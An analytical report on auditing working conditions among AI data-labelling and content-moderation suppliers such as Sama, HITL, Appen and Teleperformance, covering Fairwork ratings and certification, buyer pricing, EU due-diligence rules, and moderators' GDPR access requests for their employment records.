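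Scale AI's complaint about subjectivity has some merit, since the ratings of Sama and HITL depended heavily on how far the researchers trusted a new policy. But the company's own records could settle its claim about wages. An auditor would need to know how much people earned and how long they spent on each task, including unpaid training and rejected work. Appen could answer the criticism of its old rates with the same kind of evidence.

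### Finding and questioning the workers

Often the first obstacle is the buyer's refusal to name its suppliers. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Some of their own staff may not know. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a remark by the sociologist Antonio Casilli that people at big companies sometimes can't say how many data workers they have.

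A named supplier may pass work on to others, as HITL does to charities and small businesses. At the end of the study, HITL had active partners in Syria, Afghanistan, Kenya and Lebanon. Alyanak and colleagues could not recruit workers from every partner, and they suspect that talks with the Lebanese partner stalled because of the violence there. They therefore concentrated on how well HITL checked its partners. This was practical, but it provides less evidence about a worker in Syria than an interview would. Sama's rating likewise left out the 1 per cent of its workforce that it engaged through a company in India.

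Some HITL workers work from home, where auditors cannot observe them. The researchers offered them an online survey in five languages and did not share the link with their employers, which protected the respondents. But the researchers could not tell from the survey whether workers had enough breaks or worked longer hours than they reported.

Confidentiality agreements can stop workers from describing their tasks. Silva reports that when Amazon vets data-work companies for its cloud marketplace, it checks whether their employees sign such agreements. Alyanak and colleagues found that companies treated much of the information about who buys data work as confidential. A buyer that wanted an honest audit could exempt conversations with the auditor from confidentiality in its contracts. Without that exemption, outsiders may depend on workers to recover the paperwork, as African content moderators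 have tried to do under data-protection law.

Even without a confidentiality agreement, workers may be afraid to talk. Sama workers told Fairwork that those who spoke up risked dismissal or being "benched", which meant waiting without pay for a new contract that might never come. Short contracts make this worse, because a manager can get rid of a critic by not renewing the contract. They also make witnesses harder to find. One man told Cant and colleagues that his contract would end the following week and he had no idea whether he would get another. A yearly auditor who relied on the current staff list could miss everyone who had left since the last visit, so the auditor should also ask for a list of leavers.

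Finally, the buyer may move the work to another supplier. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model that became Gemini. About a year earlier, US workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would use new suppliers. Silva does not establish that the raise caused the decision, but workers at the new suppliers would not necessarily receive the same gains, and an audit of Appen would not cover those suppliers.

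### Prices and deadlines set by the buyer

A supplier's customers help create its working conditions, so a rating of the supplier can only partly explain them. One woman at Sama told Cant and colleagues that her daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800, and that she had worked seven days a week for over a year because of client demand. When workers complained of exhaustion, managers reminded them that they would lose their jobs if the client left. Sama promised 12-month contracts, except on projects that the client could end or shrink early.

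The price a buyer pays can limit what a supplier pays its workers. In an invented example, a buyer pays 20 cents for each labelled image. The supplier needs 8 cents for rent, managers and profit, which leaves 12 cents for the worker. A careful worker labels 15 images an hour and so earns $1.80. If the living wage is $2.40, the supplier must either find the money elsewhere or demand 20 images an hour. The higher target leaves three minutes for each image instead of four, which may also lower the quality of the labels. An auditor who visits only the supplier will find low pay or harsh targets and recommend improvements that the contract may not cover.

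Suppliers are in a weak position to ask their clients for more. Silva finds that a single client sometimes accounts for 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue, while the big technology companies spread their work over many suppliers. Google provided roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue before it stopped using the company. This weak position doesn't excuse harassment or Sama's treatment of casual workers, which a supplier can largely correct itself. But an auditor also needs to see the buyer's contract, including the price per task, deadlines, rework terms and the notice the buyer must give before ending it.

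Sama's own closure illustrates the last of these. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the Meta work and failed. In April 2026, it announced redundancies affecting about a third of its Kenyan workforce. Vota argues that the Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation, which had backed impact sourcing as a way to reduce poverty, never accounted for the risk of depending on one client. In November, less than a year after the second Fairwork rating, Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

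### The record of garment factory audits

Clothing brands have hired auditors to inspect their suppliers since the 1990s, but the audits have failed in some of the most serious cases. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private labour standard that covers safety. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories inside, but their audit scheme did not cover the building's structure.

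Factories also learned to prepare for audits. Some coached their workers and kept a false set of pay records to show auditors. The manager at Sama who stopped shouting while researchers were present did something similar on a small scale.

After Rana Plaza, brands and trade unions signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Its engineers published their findings for each factory. Brands had to agree terms that made repairs affordable for their suppliers, and stop buying from factories that refused to make the repairs. Unions could take a brand to arbitration. Factories eventually fixed most of the dangers the inspectors found.

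Data work could borrow the main idea of binding the buyer as well as the supplier, but this would be harder to enforce. A worker's fear of losing a contract is harder to document than a locked fire exit, which an engineer can photograph. Data work is also easier to move than a factory, because a technology company can send its images to another country within weeks. An agreement would have to apply wherever the buyer sends work, since one that covered a single country would give buyers a reason to leave that country.

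### Rating suppliers and certifying their customers

Fairwork now offers a certification service to companies that use data work, including AI developers. This directs attention to the buyers, who can put labour standards into their supply contracts. The service has two versions, described in Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*:

| | What Fairwork does | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | Assesses the risks and draws up a plan of action | Fairwork Onboard |
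| Full certification | Also helps to carry out the plan, then evaluates the results | Fairwork Endorsed |

The Onboard label is much weaker than the other. Its description includes no minimum score, and a company can receive it for identifying its problems and planning to fix them. In 2025, Alyanak and colleagues presented it as a first step for companies that committed to all four phases, including a follow-up audit, but the current version lets a company stop after the plan. Customers may well read "Onboard" as a sign of good conditions, much as they might misread an auditor's registration number in California.

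The Endorsed label requires a follow-up, and the experience with Sama shows that this is essential. But Fairwork would be judging the results of its own advice, the same conflict of interest that New York's hiring auditors disagreed about.

Defenders of the arrangement could argue that advice has always been part of Fairwork's method, and that it works. Sama and HITL made dozens of changes after the researchers proposed improvements, many of which an inspector who gave no advice might never have obtained. This is a strong argument for giving advice, but a weaker one for letting the adviser award the certificate, especially when the company under assessment becomes a client.

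Ratings and certificates could also conflict. If an AI developer holds the Endorsed label and Fairwork then prepares to give the developer's main supplier 2 out of 10, the low rating would embarrass both the developer and Fairwork as its certifier. Fairwork should publish its fees and explain whether different people rate and certify companies, since its description of the service does neither. A different organisation could conduct the follow-up audit, and Fairwork could publish the findings even when the company fails.

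Fairwork also runs Audit Watch, where workers and other insiders can report conditions anonymously. It could help reach workers who fear reprisal or have already left. Reports about certification clients would be most credible if someone outside the certification team read them first.

### Human review as a cloud service

The same suppliers also check AI systems after release. HITL's workers monitor some systems live, including in projects that involve watching people in care settings. In 2020, Amazon introduced Augmented AI, which lets its cloud customers send a system's outputs to human reviewers. Silva notes that Amazon advertises a round-the-clock workforce of more than 500,000 contractors for this through Mechanical Turk. Customers can instead choose from outside suppliers that Amazon has vetted for security, though nothing indicates that it vets them for working conditions. Google offers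 human evaluation through a partnership with Labelbox.

When a firm reports that "a human reviews the output", an auditor may have to examine the data-work company where that person works. Suppose a retailer pays for outside review of the applications its recruitment tool rejects, and each reviewer receives 5 cents per case. To earn $5 an hour, a reviewer must finish 100 cases, which allows 36 seconds for each. The retailer's records would show a human decision in every case, but not that reviewers earn less when they disagree with the tool, if disagreeing takes longer.

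An anonymous contractor who can click "agree" or "disagree" but can't contact the retailer or suspend the tool would probably not meet the EU AI Act's requirements for human overseers. The auditor should ask how the supplier pays its reviewers, who trained them, and what happens to those who often disagree.

HITL's practice is better in one respect, since it pays by the hour for live monitoring and by the piece only for annotation. Until April 2025, however, a worker who promised to be available and then withdrew could receive a "strike", and three strikes meant no work for six months. This rule gave workers a reason to monitor patients even when they were sick. Alyanak and colleagues report that HITL now makes exceptions for documented illness and emergencies.

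### European and international rules

The strongest legal pressure on buyers probably comes from the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires very large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers and act on them. The EU narrowed the directive before it took effect. From July 2029, it will apply to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. Silva still expects it to cover the big technology companies.

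The directive can require a buyer to change its own purchasing practices. An AI developer that found excessive hours at a labelling company might have to reconsider its deadlines as well as send the supplier a code of conduct. But companies no longer have to map their whole supply chain in detail. They can begin with a general search for likely problems, using reasonably available information, and for data work there may be very little of it. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so a labeller in Nairobi who wanted to sue would depend on national law.

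The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, has been working on rules for digital platforms. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that they should be a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The planned convention would also matter more to people who take tasks from a platform such as Remotasks than to employees of an outsourcing company such as Sama, whose main protection is ordinary labour law.

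That protection may weaken. In 2025 Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour and human-rights violations, according to Fairwork, and 35 workers had challenged it in court.

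## African content moderators' use of data-protection law to audit their employers

Workers need their employment records to take an outsourcing company to court, but some never received a copy of their own contract. Between November 2024 and March 2025, five content moderators, who check online posts for violence and other banned material, tried to get their records through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports what the moderators obtained. Most of its authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, and the other two work with PersonalData.IO, a non-profit that helps people use their data rights.

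Fairwork had relied on Sama to provide documents voluntarily. The moderators claimed a legal right to the documents they wanted, so the companies should have had to provide them, willing or not. But the moderators have that right only if an EU law applies to office jobs in Nairobi, which both companies disputed.

### Two rights and five requests

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and, if so, obtain a copy. They can also ask why it holds the data, for how long, and who else has received it. Article 20 gives them a machine-readable copy they can take elsewhere, but only of data they supplied. That would include a CV but not a contract the employer wrote, so the moderators relied mainly on Article 15. The organisation has one month to answer. It can take two more months if the request is complex, but must tell the person within the first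 month.

Three workers in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing group whose clients include TikTok and Meta, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama. All five had left their jobs. The Sama workers' files contain permits to work in Kenya and agreements with Kenyan companies, so the study seems to contain no evidence about jobs in Nigeria.

Each worker (labelled W1 to W5 in the study) first listed the data they knew the company had collected about them. PersonalData.IO's data protection officer helped them write a letter asking whether the company held their data, then a longer one naming the types of data they wanted. If something was missing, they sent up to three follow-ups.

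| Worker | Company | Received | Missing or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Teleperformance | Data-retention policy, personal data form, appointment letter | Job description, payslips |
| W2 | Teleperformance | Data-retention policy, personal data form | Contract, payslips |
| W3 | Teleperformance | Personal data form, contract, offer letter | Job description, payslips |
| W4 | Sama | Contract and extension, offer letters, confidentiality agreement, background checks | A performance rating, some payslips |
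| W5 | Sama | Contract and extension, confidentiality agreement, description of duties, training records | Signed offer letter, some payslips |

Teleperformance at first sent W1 only its general data-retention policy. It later gave all three workers a link to a payslip website, but two no longer had a password and the third could not download anything. The company's online request form did not let them request access and portability together, and its replies came from a no-reply address.

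An earlier report from the same project, *Recommendations to ensure the exercise of data access and portability rights* (Pidoux, Lamrini and colleagues, 2025), found that Teleperformance took up to 53 days to send any data after checking a worker's identity, and that Sama took 36 days in both cases. These delays could be lawful if the companies had announced an extension, but the report found that they offered little or no justification.

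It also includes a list of records that Teleperformance admitted holding. According to the 2026 study, the company said it deleted performance reviews, attendance records and CCTV footage some time after an employee left. But the list shows that Teleperformance deletes CCTV footage and computer logs after 12 months and keeps reviews, attendance and leave records in encrypted form. Encryption is no reason to refuse access if the company can still decrypt the files. The workers could have pressed for these records, which would show the hours they worked.

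Teleperformance also withheld emails between workers and managers, citing confidentiality obligations to its clients. This could prevent a worker from obtaining a complaint about working conditions, even one she wrote herself.

Companies often give incomplete answers to data access requests, even when nobody disputes that the GDPR applies. *Fulfilling data access obligations* examines research in which people request their data from online platforms and donate it to science. It identifies 14 recurring problems, mostly caused by platforms' non-compliance.

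### What the workers had signed

The study analyses three contracts and one appointment letter that W1, W3, W4 and W5 recovered. Teleperformance had hired W1 as a "Swahili customer service representative grade A", without defining the grade. The company had told W1 that the job was translating text, but W1 moderated content and trained new staff, which meant exposure to potentially traumatic material. W3, another "customer service representative", answered calls for companies such as the retailer Zalando and moderated content.

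At Sama, the title "Content Moderator" appeared in the offer letter and the contract extension but not in the main contract. W5's description of duties mentioned helping "our community" and "reports of potentially abusive content", but it never used the words "content moderation" or warned about traumatic images. A worker who relied on these documents could not have known the main risk of the job.

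| | Teleperformance | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months (W3) or one year (W1) | One year at first, then extensions |
| Weekly hours | 45 to 48, with more if the business required it | 45, plus other times "as may be necessary" without extra pay |
| Monthly pay in Kenyan shillings | 30,000 (W1) or 36,000 (W3), including housing | 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000 |
| Place of work | Wherever management decided | Inside or outside Kenya |

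Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for a week, then for three months. The study identifies this worker as W3, but W3 worked for Teleperformance, so it is unclear which Sama worker it means. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Some workers said they met their targets and never received a bonus.

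W5's salary review recorded a performance rating of 0 alongside a raise of 1,400 shillings. Pidoux and colleagues suggest that someone may have manipulated the data. The zero could also mean that nobody had entered a rating, and one document isn't enough to tell which.

The most important find was the confidentiality agreements, which Sama's two workers had signed without receiving a copy, so they could not check what they were forbidden to discuss. The agreements cover information about employees and any of the company's operations, which Tighanimine and colleagues interpret as including a worker's own hours and tasks. Workers remain bound for five years after their contract ends, and Sama can ask a court to order them to stop talking.

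Sama first sent W4 the agreement without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11 of 17. These included two of the harshest terms, the five-year rule and the clause on court orders. The omission may have been a scanning error. W4 got the page by asking again, the only time a follow-up produced more information.

A confidentiality agreement can have a legitimate purpose, since moderators see private messages and clients' internal rules, but that doesn't justify preventing colleagues from comparing their overtime. A narrower agreement could protect users and clients while leaving workers free to discuss their conditions with a union or a lawyer.

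### Whether the GDPR applies in Nairobi

Tighanimine and colleagues overstate the GDPR's reach when they say it covers any organisation that processes personal data flowing into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned are. Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the law applies to companies in two main ways. It covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, such as a head office or branch. It also covers companies without an EU establishment, but only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so this second route cannot help someone who was working in Kenya.

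Sending data to the EU for processing does not by itself make a foreign employer subject to the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) give the example of a Mexican retailer that sends its Mexican customers' data to a Spanish firm for processing. The Spanish firm must meet the GDPR's duties for processors, but the retailer does not become subject to the law. Similarly, a Kenyan employer that stored its payroll in Spain would not have to answer an Article 15 request for that reason alone.

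There is also little evidence of such data flows. Teleperformance disclosed only one recipient of data, Rödl & Partner Schweiz, whose name suggests it is based in Switzerland, outside the EU. Sama listed Kenyan public bodies and a travel agency as recipients.

The 2025 report's argument is better because it also relies on the companies' European offices. The regulators' guidelines support part of this argument. They interpret the establishment test as applying regardless of the nationality or location of the person whose data is processed. In another of their examples, a Stockholm drug company must follow the GDPR when its Singapore branch handles all its clinical-trial data. Teleperformance was therefore wrong to treat a worker's Kenyan citizenship as a reason to exclude the GDPR.

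Teleperformance's more serious argument was that a Kenyan subsidiary processed the data to carry out an employment contract. Unlike the Singapore branch, a subsidiary is a separate company and may be the sole controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. If it is, the workers would have to show that its processing was "inextricably linked" to the activities of the Paris office. Their case would be much easier if the Paris office helped decide how the subsidiary kept personnel records. The global retention policy and the group's central request form suggest that it did, but do not prove it.

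Sama is based in San Francisco and had an office in the Netherlands. The guidelines warn against applying the law on the basis of an EU presence that has only the "remotest links" to the processing. A lawyer could argue that the link was close enough if the Dutch office sold the moderators' work to European clients, but the study does not establish what the office did.

On the stricter reading, none of the four cases is fully secure. W1 and W3 have fairly strong cases because Teleperformance has its head office in Paris, while W4 and W5 have weak ones. W2, who received no contract, has the same legal argument as W1 and W3.

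Sama had the better legal grounds for refusing but sent much more. Its response doesn't prove that the GDPR applied, because Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also gives people access to their data. Sama made the workers complete a form labelled "DPG 2", which appears to be the standard form under Kenya's regulations. Future requests should cite both laws, so that a company cannot avoid answering by showing that the GDPR doesn't apply. The best way to test whether it does would be a complaint about Teleperformance to the French data-protection regulator.

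Even where the GDPR applies, a missing document is not automatically a violation, though the study treats it as one in W2's case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people are entitled to whole documents only when they need them to exercise their data-protection rights effectively. A contract contains a lot of information about the worker, but a company could argue that the standard clauses are not personal data.

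### Strong documents from five people

An employer can dismiss an interview more easily than a contract it wrote itself, and a worker can use the contract in court. The contract is particularly good evidence of what the company failed to tell its staff before they signed.

But a contract doesn't show how often a company did what the terms allowed. Checking how often a company used a clause permitting unpaid overtime requires attendance records and payslips, which were mostly missing. The workers said they had to stay until they had finished all their tasks, sometimes after public transport had stopped. This fits the clauses, but the evidence for it is their own testimony.

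The five workers were not a random sample. All had already spoken publicly about their conditions, so the companies may have treated their requests more carefully, or more defensively, than others. Tighanimine and colleagues reasonably reply that they set out only to show that the method works, not to represent the workforce. They add that precarious jobs and fear of retaliation limited the number of participants, and that interviews cannot force a company to hand over a contract. Their companion study, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, surveyed 81 workers, which provides some of the breadth that five requests lack.

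They also treat differences between the responses as a finding. W2's missing contract is more suspicious because W3 received one from the same company, and a single request could not have revealed this discrepancy. With 50 workers, the method could show whether the company routinely withheld contracts or had mishandled one file.

However, more requests would not reveal Meta's agreement with Sama on prices and deadlines. The agreement is not personal data about a moderator, so the moderator has no right to it under Article 15. The requests therefore cannot show whether a client caused the long hours.

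The project works better as an audit of how the companies handled the requests than of working conditions, because the GDPR sets clear criteria for handling requests, such as the one-month deadline. The study compares the contracts mainly with general ideas of decent and meaningful work, and leaves analysis under Kenyan labour law to future research. The union also has an interest in the result, and the workers chose which files to share. A labour lawyer with no ties to either side could check the full files against Kenyan law.

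The main drawback is the risk to the worker. Fairwork can keep an interviewee's name from the employer, but an access request has to include the worker's name and usually a copy of their ID. The documents obtained include a confidentiality agreement, which the worker may breach by quoting them. Tighanimine and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that workers will need legal support. They also recommend that workers make requests together through a union, and they have published a template. Collective requests would make it harder to single anyone out, though someone on a three-month contract might still reasonably wait until they have left the job to make one.

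### Proposed limits on access requests

The EU may soon make this kind of request easier to refuse. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws, would let organisations reject or charge for a request when someone "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. People currently do not have to give a reason for their request. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German patient was entitled to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

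*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposals to four past cases. In one, Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's software affected their work, and an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose more in 2023. The institute's researchers argue that the proposals would make such results harder to achieve, because an employer could object that the worker was collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) adds that organisations could delay their answers.

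The moderators' project would be easy to challenge because its stated purpose is to audit working conditions, and a company could quote the study's title when refusing the next request. But an analysis on the legal site Mondaq calls the proposal's practical effect speculative. The company would still have to show that the request was abusive, although a proposed recital would lower the standard of proof to a "reasonable level". Workers who want to correct a performance rating or learn who has their passport details have a genuine data-protection purpose, and should state it in the request.

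The amendments are not yet law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. Keeping it would help moderators, since Tighanimine and colleagues found companies applying narrow definitions of their own.

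FES, a German political foundation, recommends strengthening Article 80 of the GDPR instead, so that representatives can more easily act on workers' behalf. This would address the personal risk to workers better than any template, especially if a union could complain to a regulator without exposing a particular worker.

The proposed changes would not affect rights under Kenyan law. For former Sama staff, the company's closure is more urgent than the EU's negotiations. They should request their records now, while someone at the company can still answer.
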